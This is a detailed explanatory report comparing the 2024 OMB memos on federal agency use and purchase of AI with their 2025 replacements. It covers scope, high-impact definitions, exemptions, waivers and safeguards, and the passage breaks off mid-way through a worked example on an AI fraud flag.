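# US Federal Rules for Government Use and Purchase of AI: The Biden Memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 and Their 2025 Replacements

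## The four memos and the laws behind them

In 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how federal agencies are managed, issued two memos on artificial intelligence. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 covered how they buy it. On April 3, 2025, under President Trump, OMB rescinded both and replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. Agencies received the new memos that day and the public saw them on April 7, according to *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper. M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, when the government's personnel agency advised other agencies on how it applies to hiring, as FedScoop reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal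 hiring* (2026).

An OMB memo binds executive agencies but gives the public no rights to enforce, so a person affected when an agency skips a required step cannot sue under the memo itself. Enforcement happens inside the executive branch, where OMB has kept its options open. In 2023, members of the public asked OMB to make agencies' budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to this in advance, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the published reply to comments on the draft of M-24-10.

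### Whom the memos bind, and what they leave out

OMB director Shalanda Young signed the 2024 memo on AI use, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), and OMB director Russell Vought signed its 2025 replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The two memos define which agencies they cover in nearly the same words. Both bind executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. They do not cover Congress's audit office (the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), the Federal Election Commission, the local governments of Washington, D.C., and the US territories, or government-owned laboratories that contractors run. Some duties apply only to the two dozen large departments and agencies that the Chief Financial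 Officers Act lists ("large agencies" below).

Within those agencies, the memos cover new and existing AI, whether the agency built it or bought it. They do not cover an agency's regulation of other people's AI, its work on general testing standards, or basic and applied research, unless the research aims at a tool for agency use. They also do not cover an agency's examination of an AI product whose maker is under investigation. Young and Vought explain this last exclusion with the same example. The memos do not apply when an agency checks whether a tool breaks the law, but they do apply when it uses the same tool to investigate somebody else.

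The largest gap is national security. Neither memo applies to AI that is part of a "national security system", a category defined by federal law that includes intelligence, military command, weapons and classified systems. The exclusion depends on the system rather than the agency, so the memos still cover AI in the Defense Department's ordinary payroll software. Even for AI outside national security systems, intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, the safeguards that other agencies must adopt for their most consequential uses of AI. OMB only encourages intelligence agencies to apply them.

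Several commenters on the 2023 draft feared that this would let an agency escape the rules by attaching a trivial security purpose to a law enforcement or immigration system. OMB replied that Biden's executive order on AI had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum, and that federal law limits which systems qualify. Trump has since revoked that executive order, but Vought kept the exclusion for national security systems. Trump also replaced the separate memorandum, Biden's national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25), in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

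### Two statutes and two executive orders

The memos on use rest on a chain of authority that began in Trump's first term. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which set principles for federal AI outside national security and defense. The order required, for example, that AI be lawful, accurate, reliable and effective.

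The AI in Government Act became law on December 27 of the same year. Its text, which the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* reprint, gave OMB 270 days to send every agency head a memo on AI. The memo had to do four things:

- inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials in charge;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security;
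- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- supply a template for the plans that agencies would write in response.

Congress also told OMB to publish a draft for comment, and to update the memo within two years and every two years after that for ten years. Within 180 days of the memo or any update, each agency had to publish a plan for following it or state in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to.

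Two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022, Congress added two duties. OMB had to make agencies keep public inventories of their AI uses, and it had to develop a means of ensuring that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data. The contract provision expires in December 2027 and the inventory provision in early 2028.

OMB missed the first statute's 270-day deadline, which passed in September 2021, and did not release a draft for another two years. The draft came two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. GAO counted over 100 requirements for federal agencies in that order, including that OMB issue guidance on government AI and that agencies appoint Chief AI Officers.

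The extent of this authority is somewhat uncertain. One commenter questioned whether OMB could order an agency to stop using AI that fails the minimum practices. OMB cited both statutes and its older power to set binding policy on information technology. The AI in Government Act gives such an order weak support, because its verbs are "inform", "recommend" and "identify". OMB's case rests more on the older power and on a catch-all clause in the 2022 act, which lets OMB address "any other issue or concern" relevant to the appropriate use of AI and the protection of data. The provision containing that clause expires in December 2027. Still, the Trump administration evidently accepts that OMB can issue such an order, because Vought also requires agencies to discontinue AI that does not comply.

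### From the draft to the replacement

OMB published its draft on November 1, 2023, again citing the two statutes and Biden's order, as OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) records. The comment period ran from November 2 to December 5 and brought in 208 written submissions. (Copies of OMB's reply that have lost their formatting show "2082", because a footnote mark follows the number.)

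OMB changed the text in several places in response to the comments. It moved the deadline for the minimum practices from August 1 to December 1, 2024, after many commenters called the earlier date too aggressive. It added a duty to share custom-built AI code. It also required Chief AI Officers to recertify each waiver that excuses a use from a safeguard every year, and to publish a summary of it. It moved the lists of uses presumed to affect rights or safety into an appendix, where they would be easier to revise. OMB refused to ban any use outright, although commenters had proposed bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition. It also rejected a tiered scheme like the one in the European Union's AI Act.

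Young signed M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. M-24-18 followed in the autumn because the 2022 act and Biden's order both called for separate action on contracts. The December deadline for agencies to adopt the minimum practices fell less than two months before the change of president.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 as one of a long list of rescissions in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This did not cancel the memos. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, points out that the revocation nullified the order itself and did not address what agencies had done under it.

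Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It set a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance" and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit that policy. The deadline was March 24, and OMB issued the new memos ten days late.

### Why OMB replaced the memos instead of repealing them

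Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on his own, but he could not repeal the two acts of Congress. If OMB had rescinded M-24-10 without replacing it, it would have violated the AI in Government Act, and agencies would still have had to publish their inventories. Vought acknowledges in a footnote that the act "required the issuance of this memorandum".

The statute's influence is clearest in a sentence that M-24-10 and M-25-21 share almost word for word. It requires each agency to publish a compliance plan within 180 days of the memo or any update, "and every two years thereafter until 2036". The end year appears to be counted from M-24-10, with a first update due by 2026 and ten more years of updates after that. Counting from 2025 would have given 2037. Vought kept 2036, which suggests that OMB regards M-25-21 as an update in a series that Congress ordered.

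The statutes also help explain some of the wording. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's orders on racial equity before it issued M-25-21, yet the memo still tells agencies to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination, consistent with the AI in Government Act". In that act, Congress told OMB to give guidance on discriminatory effects, among other subjects.

But Congress required little beyond a memo on certain topics and the paperwork around it. The AI in Government Act doesn't specify which safeguards OMB must impose, how strict they should be, or which uses of AI they should cover, so the new administration was nearly free to decide those points.

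### Officers, boards and inventories

The administrative machinery of M-24-10 came through mostly intact, including the parts that owed their existence to Biden's order and not to statute.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Every agency, within 60 days | Every agency, within 60 days; may keep the existing one |
| Minimum grade of that officer at smaller agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
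| AI governance board at large agencies | Within 60 days; meets at least twice a year | Within 90 days; no set frequency |
| Public AI strategy at large agencies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days |
| Compliance plan | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | The same |
| Inventory of AI uses | At least once a year | The same |
| Yearly totals for uses exempt from individual listing | Required | No such duty |
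| Council of Chief AI Officers | No end date | Ends after five years unless OMB extends it |

The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) leads an agency's work on AI and oversees its compliance. Both memos require the CAIO at a large agency to hold senior executive rank. At smaller agencies, the minimum rank fell by one grade on the General Schedule, the 15-grade civil service pay scale. The change is small, but a more junior officer may find it harder to refuse a program that a senior colleague wants.

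The CAIO's duties changed more. Young listed 21, grouped under coordinating AI, promoting innovation and managing risk, while Vought lists ten. CAIOs still oversee compliance, keep the inventory and track the uses that need safeguards, and they must now also set up an independent review of those uses before anyone accepts the risk. They no longer have express duties to conduct risk assessments themselves where necessary, to set up controls that keep non-compliant AI out of use, or to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance. M-24-10 also required CAIOs to carry out part of Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, which Trump revoked on the same day as the order on AI.

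In another change, Vought tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of an AI use, reasoning that the people who answer for a program's results should also answer for its tools. This will probably speed up approvals, but the official who accepts the risk may also be the one who wants the system.

A deputy secretary or equivalent still chairs each board, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Officials for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties keep their guaranteed seats. The seat for equity is gone, and officials for procurement, personnel, customer experience and program evaluation now attend only "when relevant".

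M-24-10 specified some of the inventories' content. From 2024, agencies had to mark which uses affected rights or safety and report the risks, including risks of inequitable outcomes. M-25-21 leaves the content to later OMB instructions. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) continues the yearly inventory and calls for information on waivers. It cites the 2022 act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21 as its basis. Of these, only the order and the memo will remain after the act's inventory provision lapses in early 2028, and a president can withdraw both.

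### The administration's reasons

The White House presented the new memos as a break with the previous administration. Its *Fact Sheet* (2025) contrasted a "forward-leaning, pro-innovation" approach with the earlier "risk-averse" one and promised to end unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions. Oversight of AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval, and CAIOs would become "change agents and AI advocates". In an accompanying press release, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a "widening gap" in agencies' adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Executive Order 14179 had also given a more political reason for the change, that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

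In making the case for the change, neither the fact sheet nor the press release names a system that M-24-10 had delayed or a requirement that had stopped one. The fact sheet's examples of successful government AI include software that helps veterans' doctors find lung nodules and the navigation of NASA's Mars rover, both of which agencies were already using when the new memos came out. The role of advocate was not new, since Young had already told CAIOs to promote the benefits of AI within their agencies and to the public. The complaint about paperwork is stronger, because 21 duties for one official, many of them shared with other offices, is a lot of process, particularly for a small agency.

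The administration also said it was keeping "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and that a single category of "high-impact" AI would mark the uses that need extra care. Brookings gave more weight to this promise of continuity than to the talk of a break, and concluded that the new memo on use gives guidance similar to the old one. That conclusion is largely right for the offices, boards and reports.

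## Which uses of AI are covered, and how a use can be exempted

Both memos require the minimum practices only for uses of AI with serious consequences. An agency doesn't have to follow them for a tool it classifies as less consequential, so their effect depends largely on how the memos define the covered uses and how easily an agency can exempt one.

### The definitions

M-24-10 defined two kinds of covered AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and the decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

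M-25-21 replaced M-24-10's two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with a single category, "high-impact AI". AI belongs to this category if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects any of a list of interests, or affects one of them in a legal, material or binding way. The list differs somewhat from the one in M-24-10.

| Interest | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
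|---|---|---|
| Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | Yes, with examples such as voting and unlawful surveillance | Yes, without examples |
| Education, housing, insurance, credit and employment | "Equitable access" | "Access" |
| Critical government resources and services | Access, or the ability to apply | Access |
| People's safety | Life and well-being, including mental health | Health and safety |
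| Climate and environment | Yes | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Yes, including voting infrastructure | Yes, with no mention of voting; adds public safety |
| Strategic assets, including classified information | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions cover mostly the same uses, and FedScoop has described them as "relatively similar". The new definition is broader in one respect. M-24-10's definition of rights-impacting AI required a decision about a specific person or entity, so an agency could argue that it did not cover AI used for a general decision, such as how to set a benefit formula. M-25-21 dropped that condition, so an effect on somebody's rights is enough.

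The other changes narrow the category or leave it unchanged. Replacing "equitable access" with "access" makes little difference to coverage, since a tool that controls who gets housing meets either wording. Removing the environment from the list matters more, because a system that could cause serious pollution now qualifies only if it also affects health or another listed interest. Voting systems may still count as critical infrastructure, which Vought's memo does not define, but an agency would have to decide that itself.

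### "A principal basis"

Neither memo defines "a principal basis," although every definition of covered uses depends on the phrase. The legal commentary site Just Security read it to mean that the AI must be an important factor in a decision but need not be the predominant one. The word "a" supports this reading, since a decision can have several principal bases. Just Security also found that the Department of Homeland Security had applied the phrase narrowly under the Biden memo, so narrow readings predate the Trump memo.

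Vought explained in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area without its output being a principal basis for the decision. He added in the main text that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. An agency therefore cannot exempt a tool merely by having an official sign off on the result, but it need not apply the safeguards to every tool that an official consults.

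In practice, agencies have tended to rely on the footnote. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies often conclude that a tool is not high-impact if it does not make the decision directly. That seems to go too far, because when an output is a basis for a decision, a person usually makes the decision. The definition must therefore cover at least some tools that only advise.

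### The presumed lists

To reduce disputes, both M-24-10 and its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, list purposes for which they presume AI is covered. M-24-10 listed 14 safety purposes and 14 rights purposes, with health care in both lists. M-25-21 has a single list of 15. The memos' lists differ less in coverage than in length, because M-25-21 merged many entries. For example, one line on the "safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure" replaced a passage that named dams, power grids, water systems and nuclear reactors.

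The entries that matter most to people dealing with the federal government largely survived:

- **Law enforcement:** identifying suspects, forecasting crime, tracking vehicles, monitoring social media, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.
- **Benefits:** deciding eligibility, detecting fraud and imposing penalties.
- **Health care:** diagnosis, treatment, patient risk assessment and the allocation of care under public insurance.
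- **Federal employment:** screening, hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal. Vought added the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams, but no longer names workplace surveillance.
- **Immigration:** risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or permission to stay. The entry no longer mentions forecasting migration or tracking people's location for immigration purposes, although location tracking remains on the list for law enforcement.

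M-25-21 also drops several other purposes that M-24-10 listed. It does not name voting systems, industrial emissions, detecting emotions or deception, or copying a person's face or voice without consent. It also leaves out monitoring students, screening tenants, deciding child custody and adoption, and choosing whom to audit.

An unlisted use can still meet the definition. For example, AI that decides who receives student aid affects access to education, and a lie detector used in an investigation could affect civil liberties. (Vought tells agencies to rely on the definition for final decisions, but the sentence cites the section containing the list, apparently by mistake.) However, unlisted uses aren't covered by default, so an agency can overlook one without explanation, whereas it must give a written justification to exempt a listed use.

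Vought also changed what triggers the presumption. In 2024, it applied if an agency used or expected to use AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The agency then had to show that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Since 2025, the presumption has applied to AI in a listed category "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action.

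Read literally, this gives the presumption almost no effect. An agency must first decide that the AI is a principal basis, and by then the use has already met the most contested part of the definition. If the agency decides that the AI is not a principal basis, it could say that no presumption arose and that no written explanation is required.

Homeland Security has not read the memo that way, at least not consistently. Its inventory has a separate label for uses it presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. According to FedScoop, in January 2026 the department gave 46 active uses that label, accepted 51 as high-impact, and listed 108 as not high-impact. This fits another passage of M-25-21, which describes the listed categories as "automatically presumed to be high-impact" and requires documentation for each exemption. But an agency that wants to avoid the paperwork could still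 use the literal reading.

### Determinations and waivers

An agency can exempt a listed use completely by determining that it does not meet the definition, or it can accept that the use is covered and waive particular required practices. Under the 2024 rules, the two options took about the same amount of work. Vought's 2025 memo made determinations much easier and left waivers almost unchanged.

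| | Determination, 2024 | Determination, 2025 | Waiver, both memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CAIO, who cannot delegate | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO | The CAIO, who cannot delegate |
| Analysis | Risk assessment of the system and its context | Written documentation | Risk assessment of the system and its context |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request | Within 30 days |
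| Yearly recertification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public summary with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | Lifts all the minimum practices | Lifts all the minimum practices | Lifts only the practices it names |

M-25-21 is inconsistent about when agencies must report determinations to OMB. The main text requires CAIOs to provide them on request, but a table of deadlines at the end requires agencies to report them annually and 30 days after significant modifications. The table cites the paragraph on waivers, so its mention of determinations may be a drafting error.

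There is a reasonable case for the lighter procedure, because Homeland Security had 205 active uses in January and sending every exemption to one officer will cause delays. But Vought's memo does not define an "appropriate" official, and it does not bar the manager who wants the tool from making the determination. The CAIO can overrule a determination at any time, but this check works only if the CAIO examines it.

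The Biden memo and its 2025 replacement both allow a waiver if a requirement would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or if it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The texts therefore do not support the claim in *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, that the 2025 waiver standard is "broader, more permissive" because it includes the "unacceptable impediment" ground. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had already called that ground a "significant loophole" under the Biden rules because agencies were likely to meet it too easily.

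Langevin's argument that agencies have more discretion overall is better supported, since the determinations are easier to make and there is a new exemption for pilots. However, M-24-10 let agencies ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time, and M-25-21 does not.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a federal job. An AI system scores and ranks them, and a manager reads the ten highest-ranked applications and chooses one.

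M-24-10 lists pre-employment screening and hiring among its covered uses. The ranking significantly influences who gets the job, so the agency must presume that the system is rights-impacting. The CAIO could exempt it only by assessing the risks, concluding that the ranking is not a principal basis for a decision, and reporting this to OMB within 30 days. That conclusion would be hard to defend because, although the manager arguably makes an independent choice among the ten, nobody has looked at the other 390 applicants, and the ranking is the only reason for rejecting them.

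Under M-25-21, the use is still on the list and the definition points to the same answer. But an official other than the CAIO could now document the opposite conclusion without a formal risk assessment, and OMB might never ask to see the documentation.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published its interpretation of the rules. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by OPM's director, Kupor (2026), advised agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring and concluded that many common uses are generally not high-impact. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr also blamed incentives, because an employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse while the rest of the agency benefits from faster hiring.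 Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

Under Kupor's test, whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what "in fact supplies the justification" for that decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, the official's judgment supplies the justification, and the output is generally not a principal basis. The use is still high-impact if the official merely ratifies the output.

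Under Kupor's conditions for systems that rate or rank candidates, an official must review and certify both the results and the crediting plan, the agency's guide for scoring qualifications. The official must also justify the outcome from the underlying record and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Each score must be traceable to the plan and to the applicant's answers. If nobody can trace a score this way, the use is likely high-impact, even if an official certifies the score.

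On a strict reading, the manager in the example fails this test because they examined only ten applications. But Kupor also lets the official review how a score was derived "in summary form". An agency could have a personnel specialist check summaries for all 400 scores, confirm that they follow the plan, and certify the list. The agency would then have a good argument that the system is not high-impact, even though the ranking still determined which ten applications the manager read.

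The argument for this result is that a system adds no judgment of its own if it correctly applies the agency's scoring rules. Starr makes a similar point about checking minimum qualifications, where the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome and the AI only highlights the relevant lines. Anex-Ries objects that summaries and recommendations will probably strongly influence who is hired, and that the tools producing them can avoid the safeguards under OPM's reading.

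The disagreement is about whether "basis" means justification or influence. Kupor's approach fits the word, but it is weak in practice because many crediting plans leave room for interpretation. An official shown a plausible score with citations may well approve it, and might have approved a different score just as readily. A review careful enough to catch this would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

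Kupor acknowledges that these are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Agencies can still be stricter. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, had classified a résumé-screening tool as high-impact. It deployed the tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July, before OPM's memo came out, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

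### Reclassifications in 2026

Some agencies changed their classifications around the April 3, 2026 deadline for applying the minimum practices. The Department of Energy had listed two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as high-impact, but listed them as not high-impact in its April inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI-powered records management system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported both changes. Energy did not respond to questions about them, and EPA described only a general effort to confirm the status of its uses.

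The new labels may well be right. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant. Drafting an email or summarizing a meeting is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and filing records usually isn't either. Agencies may have been too cautious at first, as Starr says they were about hiring.

The timing is still awkward, since each change lifted the safeguards just as they became due. A single label also suits general-purpose tools poorly, because an employee could use the same assistant to summarize a meeting or to compare candidates for promotion. Copilot Studio is for building new AI agents, and the original entry may not describe their purposes. Energy could have addressed much of this by explaining what it allows staff to do with the tools.

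The Department of Energy may not have needed to classify these tools. Oak Ridge is one of the contractor-run laboratories outside M-25-21's scope, so the memo would apply to them only if the laboratory used them on the department's behalf.

The explanations in Homeland Security's July 2026 inventory vary. The department downgraded a database used in screening visa applicants, saying that it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. That reasoning is public but open to dispute, because officers use the tool with facial recognition to detect fraud. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason in the inventory, and deleted the information it had published about the tool's safeguards. M-25-21 requires a public summary of the reasons for each determination, so the agency did not comply unless it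 published one elsewhere or the law prevented it from doing so. The department also moved one tool, a Transportation Security Administration screening system, up to high-impact.

Waivers have been much rarer than determinations. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agency compliance plans. Seventeen addressed waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. This is unsurprising, since a determination takes less work than a waiver and removes every requirement at once.

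By April 2026 the Department of Energy had reported that its CAIO waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from document searches. But the department also classified the tool as not high-impact. Such tools don't need the review, so either the classification is wrong or the waiver was unnecessary. A contractor runs Los Alamos too, so the department may have been following the rules there voluntarily.

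### Pilots

The main new exemption in M-25-21 is for pilots. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies and centrally tracks it, but the agency must still apply them "where practicable". People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out where possible.

Young encouraged agencies to use pilots for the final stages of testing, but only with strong monitoring and safeguards. The 2024 exclusions covered evaluating a product before buying it and testing under controlled conditions, and Young expressly barred agencies from applying them to real-world use. Vought's exemption for pilots allows real-world use. This is sensible for small trials, because an agency can learn whether a tool works before completing a full assessment. However, the memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and agencies must publish their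 reasons for determinations and waivers but not for pilots.

Homeland Security had reported that an ICE tool for capturing and analyzing license plates became operational in September 2025. According to Tom Bowman of CDT, ICE listed the tool as a pilot in the July 2026 inventory without giving a reason, and removed the information about its safeguards, all of which had previously been marked "in-progress". ICE may have scaled the tool back. But if an agency can relabel a working system as a pilot, the pilot exemption could also cover systems that missed the deadline.

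### Homeland Security's own waiver power

Agencies also write internal AI policies, which can be stricter than OMB's. Homeland Security's revised directive took effect in September 2026 and became public in October. It keeps a ban on using AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the directive also lets the department's CAIO waive any of its requirements, including the bans. Bowman objected that the CAIO can grant waivers without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiration date.

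The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the CAIO should not be able to use a waiver under the directive to avoid M-25-21's minimum practices, which have their own waiver rules. This limit does not protect the department's bans, because OMB has never prohibited any particular use of AI. If the CAIO waives a ban, M-25-21 still requires safeguards for any high-impact use but does not forbid the use.

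The question may soon matter in practice, because in September ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behavior in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess whether any AI used under the contract is consistent with the directive.

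## Which safeguards were kept, weakened or dropped

Once an agency accepts that a use of AI is covered, it must apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI. M-24-10 had nine practices for all covered AI and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has seven for all high-impact AI. Part of the drop from 15 to seven is because Vought merged several of the old practices, but four of them have no counterpart in the new memo.

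| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes; adds costs and a signed acceptance of risk |
| Testing before use | Yes, in real-world conditions | Yes, reflecting "expected real-world outcomes" |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing | Ongoing; testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Regular review of risks | At least yearly, with new tests | Periodic, with no set interval |
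| Reducing new risks | Yes | Yes |
| Training for operators | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes, with a fail-safe if nobody can step in | Yes, with a fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Plain-language public notice | Yes | No |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups* | Yes | No |
| Monitoring for discrimination* | Yes | Only as part of general monitoring |
| Consulting affected communities* | Yes | An option to send feedback, "where appropriate" |
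| Telling people about adverse decisions involving AI* | Yes | No |
| Human review and appeal* | "Where practicable" | "When appropriate" |
| Opting out in favor of a human* | "Where practicable", with exceptions | No |

M-24-10 required the safeguards marked with an asterisk only for rights-impacting AI.

### Assessment, testing and oversight

Before deploying covered AI, an agency must still write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits and data quality. Under M-24-10, agencies also had to document the risks and were told to consider how the system might fail and whom it would affect most. M-25-21 instead calls for the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including the effects of not using AI.

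M-25-21 added two items to the AI impact assessment: a summary of direct costs and expected savings, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The signature is an improvement because it makes a named person answerable for the decision. But M-25-21 also dropped a test. M-24-10 told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, and an independent reviewer had to check that the benefits were greater. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but does not require them to weigh the benefits against the risks that remain.

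Both memos require a reviewer who did not help develop the AI. Reviewers under M-24-10 already came from inside the agency, though Langevin describes the new rule as widening the review to internal reviewers. The reviewer's role changed more. In 2024, the CAIO, an oversight board or a testing office had to ensure that the system worked as intended, and the agency had to build this evaluation into its process for releasing or overseeing software. Now the reviewer comments on the impact assessment. The official who signs to accept the risk must receive these comments but does not have to follow them.

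The testing rules changed in a similar way. An agency without access to a vendor's code or model can still query the service and observe the results, or give the vendor test data. M-24-10 also said that an agency should not use the AI unless tests showed that it would deliver its expected benefits and that the risks could be sufficiently reduced. M-25-21, which replaced it, sets no standard for passing the tests.

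For AI already in use, M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year and after significant modifications, with new real-world tests each time. M-25-21 still requires ongoing monitoring, so Langevin is not quite right to read it as moving from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. But agencies now choose how often to review a system, and they can skip testing and human review where these are not "feasible". These changes could matter for a system whose accuracy declines slowly as the people it assesses change.

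The rules on training and human oversight are close to the old ones, but Vought left out Young's instruction to train operators against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

### Discrimination

M-24-10 required agencies to check whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups than for others. They had to reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. The memo also told agencies to check whether a model might use other information, such as a ZIP code, as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race.

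Vought dropped the comparison between groups but kept several provisions on unlawful discrimination. The impact assessment must describe any information in the data about legally protected classes and include plans to mitigate negative effects such as unlawful discrimination. Monitoring must look for effects that may violate civil rights laws. The new memos do not use the term "algorithmic bias," as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2025. But M-25-21 still lists outputs that discriminate based on a protected characteristic among the risks of AI.

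Without the comparison, an agency may not notice the problem it is supposed to mitigate. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants in a group that makes up three quarters of the total, and 6% of the rest. Overall, it wrongly flags 3%, which may look acceptable, but honest applicants in the smaller group are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The arguments against requiring the comparison everywhere better support an exception than dropping the requirement. Agencies often lack data on applicants' race, and a difference in error rates doesn't prove that anybody broke the law. An agency can still run the comparison voluntarily, and it probably needs to do so to find out whether a system violates civil rights law.

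Homeland Security's internal policy has moved in the same direction. Wilkinson reported that the department removed or edited language about equity and underserved communities in its September 2026 directive. Its chief privacy officer used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now only has to ensure that it complies with them.

### Notice, opt-outs and appeals

The other three safeguards that Vought dropped gave people information or a choice. M-24-10 required agencies to describe each covered system in plain language in the public inventory, and to notify people who used a service that relied on AI and was likely to affect them. Agencies also had to tell people when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them. Where practicable, they had to let people choose a human instead of the AI.

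Appeal requirements changed less. M-25-21 requires timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", which gives agencies a lot of discretion. But M-24-10's requirement was also qualified, since it applied "where practicable" and promised a remedy only "if appropriate". The main loss is that agencies unable to offer an appeal no longer have to create some other form of human oversight. However, the new requirement also covers AI that affects only safety, which the old one did not.

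Public consultation is clearly weaker. M-24-10 required agencies to consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI, and not to use it if they concluded from the feedback that it would do more harm than good. M-25-21 requires agencies only to let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate, and an online comment form would probably be enough. It recommends nearly the same consultation methods as M-24-10 but omits outreach to federal employee groups and unions.

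### An example: a benefit denied for suspected fraud

Suppose a woman applies for federal disaster aid, and the agency denies her application mainly because an AI system flagged it as probably fraudulent. Both memos list fraud detection in government services among the uses presumed to be covered, and here the flag is a principal basis for the decision.

Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to test the system for higher error rates among some demographic groups before using it on her application. It might have had to consult civil society groups or outside experts, but not her, because Young exempted agencies from consulting the targets of fraud investigations. She also could not have opted out, because agencies did not have to offer a human alternative to AI used solely against fraud.

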